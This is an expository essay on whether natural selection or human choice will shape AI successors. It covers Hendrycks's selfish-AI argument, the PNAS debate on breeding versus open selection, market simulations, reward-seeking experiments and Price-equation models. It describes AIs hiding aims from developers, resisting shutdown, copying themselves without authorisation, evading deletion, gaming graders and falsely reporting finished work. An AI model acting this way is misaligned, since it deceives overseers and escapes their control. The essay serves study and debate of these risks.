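# Successors by Competition and Successors by Choice: Natural Selection, Design and the Future of Minds

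## Succession, selection and choice

Succession is the passing of control over the future from humans to other beings. The most likely successors at present are artificial minds, meaning software or machines that could take over work and decisions from people. Competition might favour these minds so strongly that they end up in charge regardless of what anyone wants, much as firms with lower costs displace their rivals. Or people might decide that artificial minds ought to have control and deliberately give it to them. Successionism is the view that succession by AI would be good, or that humans should accept it.

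Succession is defined by control, meaning who makes the decisions that shape the long run. If humans still made those decisions, there would have been no succession, even if billions of AI systems did most of the world's work. Succession would have occurred if AI systems made them, even with more humans alive than ever before.

Succession and human extinction are therefore separate events. An asteroid could kill everyone and leave no successor. Humans could also lose control and live on, perhaps comfortably, as horses and dogs do under human rule. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, the financial economists Lo and Zhao (2026) present a model in which evolution can favour AI systems that help humans, but not enough to stop the human population from shrinking. There may also be no clear handover. *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary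 Biology, 2025) describes research on whether humans and AI could merge into a single "evolutionary individual", as simpler organisms once merged into complex cells.

### Natural selection without biology

Natural selection is the process in which heritable traits become more common because their bearers leave more copies or descendants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* gives one of Charles Darwin's examples. Wolves with longer legs run faster, catch more prey and avoid starvation. Their pups tend to have long legs too, so over many generations long legs spread through the population.

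The geneticist Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three principles, which biologists and philosophers have reworded many times since. In their usual form, the conditions are:

- variation: members of a population differ in some trait;
- heredity: offspring resemble their parents in that trait more than they resemble other members;
- differential reproduction: members with one version of the trait leave more offspring than members with another.

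Lewontin pointed out that any entities with variation, reproduction and heritability may evolve, whether they inherit traits through genes, culture or some other mechanism. They can do so without competing for anything scarce. If two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use and one divides faster, that strain will make up a growing share of the total.

Lewontin also described experiments by Spiegelman and colleagues on bare RNA molecules in a test tube. The tube held the chemical building blocks of RNA, an enzyme that copies it, and a single starting RNA molecule. Occasional copying mistakes produced mutants. When the experimenters added a substance that interferes with copying, ordinary RNA took 4.1 minutes to double in quantity and one resistant mutant took 2.0. In an hour of unchecked growth, the mutant would double thirty times and the original fewer than fifteen, increasing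 the ratio of mutant to original about 40,000-fold. Without the substance, both types doubled every minute and the mutant had no advantage. The molecules were not alive, and whether the mutant had an advantage depended on what the experimenters had put in the tube.

Fitness is the rate at which a type leaves copies or descendants. Textbooks often define it as a number of offspring, but the philosopher Godfrey-Smith (2007) showed in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* why the definition must account for time. Suppose every individual splits into two, type A after one day and type B after two days. Each individual has two offspring, but A grows by a factor of 2 per day and B by the square root of 2, about 1.41. After ten days, one A has become 1,024 and one B has become 32.

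A high rate of copying is not evidence of merit. Lewontin counted cancer as natural selection among the cells of a body, in which some cells escape the normal controls, reproduce very rapidly and crowd out the rest. Those cells have high fitness, because fitness measures only reproductive success, but they may kill the patient. Radiation and chemotherapy change the environment so that dividing cells fare worse, which shows that people can sometimes intervene in a selection process once they understand it.

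AI systems can meet the three conditions. Lo and Zhao describe how models replicate through deployment and through distillation (the training of one model on another's outputs), vary through training, and compete for computing resources, capital and attention. A lineage is a line of systems in which later ones inherit traits, code or weights (the numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine its behaviour) from earlier ones. Selection does not require the systems to want to reproduce. If developers test ten candidate models, build the next version on the best and drop the others, the best model's traits become more common. Even the philosopher Maarten Boudry, who is sceptical about the danger, accepts in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) that Darwinian selection works just as well in silicon as in carbon.

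Disagreement starts with who controls reproduction. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control which systems reproduce, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. This report calls them breeding and open selection. Godfrey-Smith notes that the distinction between natural and artificial selection has no theoretical importance within biology, and that selection can still operate when variation is directed towards a goal. The distinction matters a good deal for succession, however, because under breeding a trait spreads only if it suits the breeders or escapes their notice. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) likewise starts from the observation that, at least at first, humans will decide which systems receive computing resources, and hence which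 lineages grow.

The three conditions also do not determine what will spread, or whether anything will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes populations in which each type does better when it is rare, so selection maintains a stable mixture. Predicting the traits of future AI systems requires knowing what makes a system likely to be copied, which the theory alone does not specify.

### Evolutionary futures and chosen futures

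Selection can also act on states, firms and ways of life, and it may determine humanity's long-run course. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi (2023), a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, defines an evolutionary future as one where competition between actors makes the world develop in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. Assadi compares the outcome with what the actors who were dominant before the competition began would have picked if they had been able to steer. The future is evolutionary if the world ends up persistently and significantly different from that, and chosen if it falls within the range they would have picked or agreed on.

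Compromise counts as choice. If three great powers want three different futures and settle on a fourth that is nobody's favourite, the outcome is still chosen because it lies within what Assadi calls their "bargaining range". Competition that someone set up for a purpose also counts as choice. A society may want businesses to compete for customers and politicians to compete for votes because it likes the results. A future is evolutionary when it is produced by competition that emerged from uncoordinated actions and that nobody set up for a purpose.

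Assadi sets a low bar for who must choose and how. It would be enough for certain people, at a single moment, to settle the aims of very capable AI systems that then kept the world on that course, even if the group were small and the rest of the population hated the result. But choosing a future also requires knowing roughly where each course of action leads, which is a demanding condition. Assadi sets this problem aside to concentrate on coordination, which leaves it unclear whether leaders have chosen their future if they coordinate perfectly, pick a course together and arrive somewhere none of them foresaw.

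Competition could produce an evolutionary future in two ways. It might settle into a stable arrangement that lasts indefinitely, because technology has stopped changing and the same practices keep winning. Or it might change what the actors want. A later generation could then stop the competition and choose freely, but with values that the competition had already shaped. Artificial minds make the second way easier to imagine. They might copy themselves quickly and accept modifications that suit them better to their jobs. After enough rounds, their goals could be far from anything their makers intended.

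Succession and the evolutionary future overlap, but either could happen without the other. Humans could spread through space under competitive pressure without any artificial minds taking part, and every group that paused to enjoy its resources would lose ground to groups that did not. Succession could also happen by choice, if the dominant actors wanted it.

An evolutionary future is not bad by definition. Assadi says it could be worth choosing, and observes that today's world contains many good things despite being largely the product of evolutionary processes. The worry rests only on the claim that fitness and moral desirability are different properties and that it would be strange for them to match perfectly. If the best possible future is vastly better than a merely decent one, even a modest mismatch could mean losing a great deal of value. A chosen future could also be bad, since a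 tyrant who conquered the world and arranged it to his taste would have chosen its future.

### How farming replaced foraging

Assadi's main historical example is the spread of agriculture. Farming produces more food per acre than hunting and gathering, so farming societies could support larger populations. As populations grew, farmers and foragers fought over land, and the larger groups tended to win. Foragers migrated, died or took up farming. After thousands of years, nearly everyone lived by agriculture.

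Farming did not obviously benefit the people who adopted it. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than foragers. The geographer Jared Diamond called the change "the worst mistake in the history of the human race". Assadi replies that it was not really a mistake, because nobody made the decision. Global coordination was impossible with Stone Age technology.

The shift from foraging to farming meets all three of Lewontin's conditions. Groups differed in how they fed themselves, children learned the method from their elders, and groups that farmed grew faster. Farming increased fitness even though it worsened health. Hunter-gatherers kept their way of life on remote islands that farmers did not yet have the ships to reach, such as the Andamans in the Indian Ocean, where some Andamanese still forage. This is what one would expect if competition for land drove the shift elsewhere.

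The example has weak points. Assadi presents the competitive account as a plausible interpretation of the genetic and archaeological evidence, and the claim that most people would have refused farming is a guess about people who never faced the question. Many bands presumably did decide to plant crops, but competition had already narrowed the options of any band that planted to avoid being outnumbered by its neighbours. The verdict on farming also depends on when it is made. Most people alive today are richer, longer-lived and more literate than nearly everyone before them, and their societies grew out of agricultural ones. But the early farmers whose hardship made this possible did not choose it or live to see it.

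Assadi partly accepts that modern history looks different. Constitutions and religions have shaped history for centuries, and many countries restrict nuclear power more tightly than fossil fuels at some cost to their economies. Two features of the present may explain why competition has not prevented such choices. Wealth per person is far above subsistence, which leaves room for choices that bring no competitive advantage, but it cannot grow forever on fixed resources, and population growth could eventually use up the surplus. Technology also changes so fast that no practice has time to spread worldwide before conditions change. If technical change slowed, selection would have time to work again. Both points concern the very long run and do not imply that competition will take over soon. Assadi concludes only that we should not rule out its eventually doing so unless we are very confident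 that world government, strong international coordination or a lasting advantage of defence over attack will come about.

### From Butler to Hanson

People began thinking about machine successors almost as soon as Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859. The history *Babbage Meets Darwin* finds an early comparison in an 1860 review by the American botanist Asa Gray, who imagined boats that reproduced and diversified into skiffs and sloops as people kept the best for each use.

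In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler, then a sheep farmer in New Zealand, sent a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines* to a Christchurch newspaper under the name Cellarius. Butler wrote that machines were developing far faster than animals or plants ever had, and that their usefulness to humans played the part that natural selection plays in nature. On the question of who would next rule the earth, he wrote that "we are ourselves creating our own successors". He expected these successors to treat people kindly rather than kill them. Machines would need people to build, feed and repair them, so they would look after people for the same reason that people look after their livestock.

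Butler also saw that this protection would last only until machines could reproduce without help, and that humans had every incentive to give them that ability. The letter closes by calling for the destruction of every machine. Butler added that if this is impossible, it proves that human servitude has already begun. The tone is playful, and commentators still argue about how much of it Butler meant. Lo and Zhao open their paper with Butler's sentence about kind treatment and answer that dependence on humans favours helpful AI only if humans direct their support to the systems that help them, and that the effect can fade as AI becomes more autonomous.

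Other Victorians developed the idea differently. Around 1867 the future economist Alfred Marshall described to a Cambridge discussion club a machine that could learn and make others like itself. Its descendants would vary slightly by accident, and those best suited to their surroundings would find fuel most easily, so natural selection would be in full operation. In an 1879 book of essays by the novelist George Eliot, the narrator foresees machines that supply, repair and reproduce themselves. They replace humans, who die out, leaving a planet full of intricate activity but without consciousness. In Butler's version, the machines keep humans as pets or livestock.

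In the twentieth century, the computer provided a possible mechanism for the speculation. *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (Bostrom, 2005) credits the statistician I. J. Good with first clearly stating, in 1965, that a machine better than humans at every intellectual task could design still better machines and leave human intelligence far behind. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec expected intelligent robots to outgrow their makers and culture to pass from human bodies into machines that evolve much faster than genes can. He welcomed this because he saw the robots as humanity's children, and parents can be glad when their children surpass them.

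Later writers paid more attention to how competition would change the successors themselves. The economist Robin Hanson wrote in 1998 about colonists racing to claim the resources of space, and in *The Age of Em* (2016) about an economy run by software copies of human brains. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in a 2004 essay and in *Superintelligence* (2014), raised the possibility that competition could remove much of what makes minds worth having. Butler and Moravec had imagined successors superior to humans in almost every way, but Bostrom's work made it a serious question whether successors that won such a competition would be better than the losers in any other way.

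### Three separate questions

Much of the argument about succession runs together three questions that call for different kinds of evidence.

One question is what will happen. That depends on how strongly competition will act on AI systems, who will control their reproduction, and whether governments and companies can agree on limits. Someone who thinks succession would be a disaster may still judge it likely.

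How good the result of succession would be depends on what the successors are like, including whether they are conscious and how well their lives go, and on what happens to the humans who remain. We can't tell this from a forecast of which type will spread, since a type can spread without being better than what it replaces.

The last question is whether it matters in itself how the successors came about. Two futures could match in every detail, with the same minds living the same lives, but in one, people chose these successors after discussion, while in the other, the successors won a competition that nobody had wanted. Someone who cares only about outcomes will rank the two equally, but others may feel that in the second future humanity has been wronged or has lost something.

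## The argument that selection will pick successors whatever humans intend

Humans build AI systems, so it may seem obvious that humans will decide what those systems are like. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition will decide it instead. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and wrote the paper for a wide audience. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

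- Companies and militaries compete, and those that hand more work and more decisions to AI tend to win.
- This competition makes natural selection a dominant force in AI development.
- Natural selection tends to favour selfish traits.
- So the most influential AI systems will be selfish.

Hendrycks illustrates the competition with the example of a company that uses AI for its advertising. At first, staff give the system detailed instructions and check the results. After a year without mistakes, they stop checking and simply ask for another campaign. Later they may let it use a bank account and hire people. Each step saves time or money, and rivals that refuse to take it fall behind. Hendrycks expects political and military decisions to pass to AI in much the same way.

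AI systems can meet Lewontin's three conditions, but that alone does not make selection strong enough to override what designers want. Hendrycks points to the speed of digital reproduction, since many generations of AI could pass in the time it takes to raise one child. He also cites the history of chess programs. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that engineers could inspect. AlphaZero learned chess in the 2010s by playing against itself and became much stronger, but nobody had written its strategy or could easily read it. Developers gave up transparency to gain performance, and Hendrycks expects them to keep making such trades. The example shows that competition can outweigh a property engineers value, but not that losing this property made the systems dangerous, since AlphaZero only plays board games.

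Hendrycks uses "selfish" to mean behaviour that spreads one's own information at the expense of others, whether or not this is intended. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by rivals, because the mothers are then ready to mate sooner. A gene that made males kind to all cubs would not last long. Similarly, if one company tells its AI never to break the law and another tells its AI not to get caught, the second AI has more options and will sometimes do better. An AI that is easy to switch off is also less likely to survive than one so entangled in a company's daily work that switching it off would be a nuisance.

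This definition of selfishness is broad. Hendrycks says that an AI that takes over a task and leaves a person jobless is often behaving selfishly. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which he wrote with Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside, counts an AI as selfish if it helps people build systems that are more intelligent but harder to understand. By that standard, a product can be selfish while doing exactly what its buyers want. The broad definition makes the conclusion easier to reach but also less alarming. For humans to lose control, AIs would need narrower traits, such as deceiving people, seeking power and resisting shutdown, and the claim that selection favours these traits needs separate support.

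Hendrycks does not present the outcome as certain. Selection "may be" a dominant force, and unprecedented global coordination could stop it. But altruistic systems from some developers would not be enough if other developers built less scrupulous systems that outcompeted them.

### Why natural cooperation would not protect humans

Hendrycks also considers whether natural selection could produce AI systems that help people, as it has produced vampire bats that feed hungry neighbours and worker ants that never breed. He argues that the mechanisms that make cooperation possible in nature would not help humans, or would even work against them.

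Direct reciprocity means helping someone who is likely to return the favour. Indirect reciprocity means helping to gain a good reputation, which brings help from others. Both benefit the helper only while the other side has something to offer, a limit Butler had seen in 1863. People, for example, cooperate with one another but rarely with ravens. Hendrycks expects that once AI systems can do everything better than humans, they will exchange favours with one another and gain little from exchanging them with us.

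Kin selection favours helping relatives, because relatives are likely to carry the same genes. Biologists usually write the condition as *rb > c*, where *r* is the relatedness of the two individuals, *b* the benefit to the recipient and *c* the cost to the helper. Full siblings have an *r* of one half, so a gene for helping them can spread if the benefit is more than twice the cost. Between a human and an AI, *r* is effectively zero, so no benefit is large enough to meet the condition. Two copies of the same model would have an *r* close to 1. If kin selection acted on AI systems, it would make them favour one another.

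Group selection can favour self-sacrifice when groups of cooperators beat groups of egoists. For this to protect humans, a mixed group of humans and AIs would have to outperform a group of AIs alone, and Hendrycks sees no reason why it would once humans contribute nothing. Cooperation within a group also often goes with hostility towards outsiders. Chimpanzees, for example, help members of their own troop but attack other troops mercilessly.

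Finally, more intelligent systems might discover that it is wrong to harm people. Hendrycks replies that this would protect us only if reason could discover moral truths, those truths were good for humans, and an AI that knew them would act on them. Each of these conditions is open to doubt. An AI convinced that it should maximise total pleasure might decide that humans use too much space and energy, and that digital minds could get more pleasure from the same resources.

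Hendrycks has more hope for rewards and penalties, for something like a conscience built into AI systems, and for institutions that restrain them. People would have to design all of these.

The discussion of natural cooperation mostly concerns AI systems that already choose whom to help. Until systems can do that, people choose which ones to copy, and a system can serve its users without being related to them or expecting a favour in return. Wheat is not related to farmers, but it feeds them because for thousands of years they sowed seed from the plants that fed them best.

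### Cowen asks for a model

The economist Tyler Cowen thought that the paper largely left out human choice. In *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, a post on the blog Marginal Revolution, he asked why Hendrycks relied on verbal argument when evolutionary biology and economics are full of formal models. He also asked what calculation could support Hendrycks's estimate that the probability of doom was above 80%.

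Cowen wanted any model to include two simple assumptions. One was that people will copy and recommend the AI systems that please them, so AI will evolve to please people, at least for a while. Most employers do not want ruthless assistants, though some people may.

The other was that people can make contracts with AI systems. Economists use principal-agent theory to study how a principal can get good work from an agent without watching everything it does. If the agent doesn't mind risk, the principal can let it take the gains and losses from its work, which gives it a strong reason to do the work well. An agent that dislikes risk will want steadier pay and will put in less effort, but it may still do a fair amount. If an AI did no useful work, people would stop investing in it.

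The request was reasonable, and formal models of selection among AIs have since appeared. Cowen's assumption about contracts is the weaker of his two, because a contract influences only an agent that wants what the principal can offer and cannot simply take it. His assumption about pleasing people is harder to dismiss, although Hendrycks had partly anticipated it. A system can spread because it is useful or because it seems useful, and when it knows more than its users, they may reward it for telling them what they already believe.

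### Dog breeding and Darwinian spaces

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and his fellow philosopher Simon Friederich turn the point about human choice into a general objection. They accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that this is a reason to expect selfishness.

The argument starts from an idea in Godfrey-Smith's later work. Populations can meet Lewontin's conditions in very different ways, so Godfrey-Smith places them in an imaginary "Darwinian space", where each dimension is a feature that affects how selection works. One dimension is how faithfully offspring copy their parents. Another is how far success depends on an individual's own traits rather than on luck. A third is whether small changes in traits bring small changes in fitness, which allows a population to improve step by step. Wild animals and plants are typical cases, and selection among them can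 build complex adaptations without any planning. Slime moulds, empires and most computer viruses are marginal cases.

AI development differs from evolution in the wild on several of these dimensions. Companies borrow ideas from competitors, so a new system inherits from many sources. Engineers sometimes replace a whole design at once instead of changing it gradually. Above all, people with some foresight decide which variants to make and which to keep. Boudry and Friederich think the choice of which to keep matters more, because even random variation will produce useful results if a sensible breeder does the selecting.

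Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of shifting between two meanings of natural selection. He uses Lewontin's conditions, which cover breeding as well as selection in the wild, to show that selection applies to AI. But his expectation that AI will be selfish comes from selection in the wild, which is blind. Dog breeding also meets all three conditions, and it has produced many meek and obedient breeds because people killed aggressive dogs or stopped them from reproducing. Other owners wanted fighting dogs and bred those, so Boudry and Friederich warn that "domesticated" does not mean "safe". If an army selected AI systems for killing, the systems would be dangerous even though the army fully controlled their reproduction.

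A market has many breeders and nobody in charge, so it might produce traits that none of them wanted. Boudry and Friederich answer with the examples of aviation and nuclear power, which became safer over decades of competition because passengers cared about safety, regulators set standards, and negligence was expensive. After the 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures, legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. They admit that AI is a harder case, because it has far more uses than a reactor and engineers don't fully understand how it works. Another difference is that a plane crash is public and kills the airline's own customers, so it puts much more pressure on the company than an AI that quietly misleads people who never bought it.

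On the difficulty of understanding AI, they note that farmers bred plants and animals for millennia without knowing about genes. But one of their own examples shows the risk of this, since potato breeders often ended up with poisonous plants after activating a dormant gene.

A clever enough AI might also work out what its developers were selecting for and hide its real aims. Boudry and Friederich reply that an AI with selfish aims to hide is already selfish, so the deception cannot explain how selection made it that way. A Darwinian account would need each generation to be slightly more selfish than the last without the developers noticing and selecting against it. This is a good reply to Hendrycks's account of where selfishness comes from, but it does less to answer the fear of losing control, because the unwanted aims could come from training, and selection would then only need to preserve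 them.

Boudry and Friederich accept that there is a danger if AI systems "go feral" by copying themselves without supervision and competing for computing power and money. They would expect many generations of such open selection to produce AIs that seek dominance and resist being switched off. They also suggest that highly intelligent AIs would plan their own development instead of leaving it to blind selection. That would make the process less Darwinian but would not return control to humans.

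### The exchange in PNAS

In April 2026 Müller and colleagues made the argument in PNAS, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences, in their paper distinguishing breeder from ecosystem scenarios. They agree with Boudry and Friederich that control over reproduction matters, but they doubt that humans can keep AI in the breeder scenario. They report that open selection reliably produces cheating, parasitism and manipulation even in very simple systems.

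Their main reason is that farmers selected cattle and maize for traits such as milk and size, which don't affect whether humans can control them, whereas developers select AI systems for cognitive ability. A system would need that ability to deceive people and escape, as the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* explains. Eörs Szathmáry, one of the three researchers, is based at the centre.

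They also argue that incomplete control can select for AIs that evade it. If a security measure deletes 99% of unauthorised copies of some AI, the surviving 1% will include a disproportionate number that can evade the measure, and the next generation will descend from these survivors. Antibiotics have produced resistant bacteria in the same way. An organism also doesn't need to be clever to be dangerous, since the rabies virus manipulates the behaviour of mammals. Müller and colleagues conclude that humans must keep complete, centralised control over the reproduction of AI systems.

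In a commentary, Boudry agreed that uncontrolled evolution would be a serious threat but thought the paper overstated how close it was. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, the essay he condensed for the journal, he argued that cognitive ability does not bring a desire to dominate. Developers have been improving chess programs for decades, and programs far stronger than any grandmaster are no harder to control than weak ones. When AI companies discover deceptive behaviour, they retrain the model, so deception reduces fitness.

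The chess example is not very reassuring. Boudry and Friederich themselves observed that a chess program does not know what it is or how people trained it. They also said that developers have strong incentives to build systems that do. A system that understands how its developers choose among models might try to influence its own selection, which a chess program cannot do.

Boudry also thinks humanity would survive an escape. He expects a long arms race between escaped AIs and defenders, because parasites rarely wipe out their hosts and predators rarely eat all their prey. He concedes that prehistoric humans drove several large animals to extinction, but points out that escaped AIs would also have to compete with tame ones. Those extinctions deserve more weight than he gives them, because they are the case in which one side was far more intelligent than the other. Whether tame AIs could offset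 that advantage depends on how well breeding has worked.

In *Reply to Boudry*, which PNAS published alongside the commentary, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) appealed to the precautionary principle, according to which governments should not wait for scientific certainty before acting against serious or irreversible harm. They added that breeders will have to judge complex AI systems by their behaviour, because nobody will understand their inner workings well enough, and that tests of behaviour can miss rare disasters. If a system fails catastrophically once in a million uses, for instance, a trial of 10,000 uses has about a 1% chance of revealing the problem, but a billion uses after release would produce roughly a thousand failures.

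The reply also cited recent studies in which AI systems copied themselves without human help, and in some cases without authorisation. Müller and colleagues say that this makes a transition to open selection possible, though they do not call it a result of evolution.

Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, continued the argument outside the journal. He objected that the precautionary principle covers the dangers of a new technology but not the harm of doing without it. Opposition to nuclear power, for example, led to deaths from coal and other fossil fuels. He accepted that breeders will have to judge AI by its behaviour, but said that animal breeders had always worked that way. He also denied that current AI systems have goals of their own. He argued that deception in nature benefits the deceiver's genes, whereas fooling people has no effect on whether a deployed language model is copied in future.

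That last claim seems too strong. People keep using systems that satisfy them, and a system that falsely but convincingly reports that it has finished a job may satisfy its users until they find out. But Boudry is right that this kind of selection differs from an animal's struggle to survive. He also supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents, so the two sides agree on the most urgent practical question.

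### Four cases on the border

The distinction between breeding and open selection looks clear when one imagines a kennel and a jungle. Real systems are harder to classify.

The Darwin Gödel Machine is a research system that evolves AI agents for writing code. It picks an agent from an archive, uses a language model to produce a modified version and tests that version on a set of coding problems. Over time the agents also become better at modifying agents. Müller and colleagues see this as a step towards open selection, because the process is open-ended and improves itself. Boudry points out that humans chose the tests, which include fixing bugs in existing software, and that an agent's score largely determines whether it has offspring. Boudry seems right to classify this as breeding, but no person needs to look at each agent before it reproduces. Any trait that raises scores can spread, including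 one the test writers would dislike.

Open-weight models raise a different difficulty, because their developers publish the weights and anyone can copy and modify them. Müller and colleagues think this resembles ecology more than animal husbandry. The original company may select for docility, but a social media platform may then select for whatever keeps users engaged, and criminals may select for the ability to get past filters. Boudry calls this breeding with many breeders, and notes that medieval farmers also produced their crop varieties through countless separate decisions. He expects breeders with different tastes to produce different kinds of AI, not one dominant selfish kind.

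Boudry is right that a person is behind each choice, but that doesn't mean people have chosen the result. If breeders cannot coordinate, their choices could lead to an evolutionary future, much as separate decisions to plant crops did in Assadi's example. Diversity would help only where the breeders want different things. If they all want cheap systems that need little supervision, the varieties may become alike in those respects.

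Computer viruses, by contrast, have reproduced without their owners' permission since the 1980s. Boudry treats them as the closest existing thing to feral AI and notes that the arms race with security companies has never led to a real catastrophe. This is useful evidence about how well defenders cope with software that copies itself, but weaker evidence about evolution. Boudry and Friederich, who class viruses as marginal, point out that most copy themselves without useful variation and depend on human programmers for improvements. An AI that could write better versions of itself would not have that limitation. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* describes one possibility raised by Müller and colleagues, in which a language model predicts what functions it needs to survive and then finds code that supplies them.

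Tierra is the clearest and safest example of open selection. It is a computer environment in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time, and no human chooses which ones reproduce. Parasites appeared that exploited other programs, followed by parasites of the parasites, though nobody had programmed them to be selfish. But the environment was sealed, and the programs competed only with one another. Tierra therefore supports the claim that open selection produces exploitation, but it is little evidence of whether AI systems will ever have the opportunity to evolve this way.

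The four cases show that "who controls reproduction?" combines several questions, including who makes the copies, who sets the standard for success and whether anyone can stop the process. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, a letter that PNAS published a week after the reply, Rana and Singh (2026) proposed replacing the single distinction with a checklist. It covers whether a system can create new instances of itself, whether changes to its prompts, memory or code persist, whether it has ways of producing variation, what selection pressures act on it, and what access it has to the outside world. Rana and Singh want regulators to ask, "Can this system become a lineage?" They cite a recent agent that rewrites its own prompt, skills and memory while it works. Such an agent has persistence and variation even though it has not escaped human control.

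### Whether breeders get the traits they select for

Boudry and Friederich's reassurance depends on breeders getting roughly what they want. Animal breeders often also get traits they didn't select for, because selecting for one trait can change others linked to it. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) showed how this can happen with AI agents.

The researchers set up populations of twenty agents that answered arithmetic questions with five-digit numbers. All the agents ran on the same language model and differed only in their system prompts, the instructions that tell a model how to behave. Each agent started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong. When an agent went bankrupt, they replaced it with a new one whose prompt was a reworded copy of a prompt from one of the five most profitable agents. They never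 told the agents about the payments or gave them any feedback.

In one market, agents paid a fine of 500 for each wrong answer, so an agent needed to be right 80% of the time to break even. Over 25 rounds, average accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. The other market had no fines, but agents paid one unit for every token (a short piece of text) they produced. Agents wrote an average of 309 tokens at the start. An agent that kept writing that many would lose 209 units a round and go bankrupt in the fifth round. Average use fell to 160 tokens, and accuracy fell from 37% to 10%.

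Accuracy collapsed even though nobody had rewarded wrong answers. Language models do long calculations better when they write out the steps, so prompts that saved tokens also ruined the arithmetic. By the end, successful prompts contained instructions such as "You are a silent calculator". In eight of the ten runs of this market, the whole final population descended from a single founding agent. When Pilgrim and colleagues instead removed agents at random, accuracy if anything drifted upwards, so rewording the prompts does not explain the collapse.

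The market was artificial, and a customer who checked the answers would soon have gone elsewhere. The result matters most for work that customers can't or don't check. It also shows how selection can produce a harmful trait without any scheming by the AI, since the agents did not know they were competing.

Training raises a closely related problem. In reinforcement learning, a grader, usually automated, scores a model's attempts at a task, and the training process strengthens whatever led to high scores. Developers hope the model will learn to do what they intend, but it may instead learn to work out what the grader will reward, and do that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model behaves identically to the intended one whenever the grader rewards what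 the developers want.

Researchers from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research separated the two by changing what models believed. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in its training and trained copies of each on invented documents. Some copies learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and others learned the reverse. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

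A version from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed that the grader cared about finishing the task, and 9% of the time when it believed that the grader cared about honesty. An earlier version did so 40% and 24% of the time, so the effect of beliefs about the grader grew from 16 percentage points to 78. Across fourteen coding evaluations, the tendency to side with the grader against users or developers also rose on average, though not equally in all of them. The experiment shows that training for ability alone can strengthen a trait that nobody intended, but it does not measure how released models behave, because these versions of o3 had received no safety training.

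*Physics of RL*, which presents a mathematical toy model of reinforcement learning, offers a theoretical reason to expect this. It suggests that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. A habit that helps only with chess gets no reinforcement from a biology problem, but guessing what the grader will reward can help with both. In the model, enough variety in the training tasks could make reward-seeking dominant even when it was very rare at the start.

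Neither reward-seeking nor the behavior of the silent calculators is the selfishness that Hendrycks predicted. A reward-seeker pursues a good score, not copies of itself. Training also differs from natural selection among rival systems, since it repeatedly adjusts the weights of one model. But developers tend to keep and build on models that score well, so a trait that raises scores can pass to later models without anyone wanting it. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports that language models learned hidden shortcuts in test environments while their normal scores stayed the same or improved, and that some shortcuts spread through further training. This supports a more modest claim than Hendrycks's, that developers who select for traits they can measure may also get traits they did not select for.

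Breeders can still reject the result, and Boudry counts on this, but they can act only on problems they find in testing. Højmark and colleagues warn that a reward-seeking model may do well on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, because those tests are graded too. Further training against bad behaviour may not help much if it teaches the model what earns reward in particular settings without changing its underlying preferences.

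## Two mathematical models of selection among AIs

Cowen asked for a formal model of selection among AIs, and two appeared in 2026. In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, Kenneth Harris of University College London models AI systems that design their own successors while humans decide which of them receive computing power. Lo and Zhao model a contest between AIs that help humans and AIs that use all their resources to copy themselves. Both build on the mathematics of biological evolution, including an equation for tracking how traits spread.

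### The Price equation

George Price published the equation in 1970, while working in London on the theory of kin selection. It gives the change in the average of any measurable trait from one generation to the next:

change in average z = Cov(w, z)/W + E(w × Δz)/W

Here *z* is how much of the trait an individual has, *w* is its fitness and *W* is the average fitness of the population. Cov(w, z), the covariance of fitness and the trait, is positive if individuals with more of the trait tend to leave more offspring, and negative if they tend to leave fewer. Δz is the average difference in the trait between an individual's offspring and the individual, and E is the average over the population. The first term is therefore the effect of selection, and the second is the effect of imperfect inheritance, which biologists call transmission.

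Suppose a population of 100 AIs contains 50 helpful ones with a fitness *w* of 1.0 and 50 self-directed ones with a fitness of 1.2. Let *z* be 1 for a helpful AI and 0 for a self-directed one, so the average of *z* is the helpful share. Average fitness is 1.1. The covariance of *w* and *z* is the average of *wz* (0.5) minus the product of their averages (0.55), or −0.05. Dividing this by average fitness gives about −0.045. If copies are exact, the second term is zero, so the helpful share falls from 50% to about 45.5%. Counting gives the same answer, since 50 of the next generation's 110 AIs are helpful. After ten generations at these rates, the share would be about 14%.

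Developers can also change traits directly, and the second term includes these changes. Suppose they retrain one in ten of the self-directed AIs' copies to be helpful. The helpful share then rises to 56 of the 110 AIs, or about 51%, even though selection works against helpfulness as strongly as before. Retraining one in twelve would keep the share at exactly half. *The generalized Price equation* (2020) describes this as a general separation between selection and transmission.

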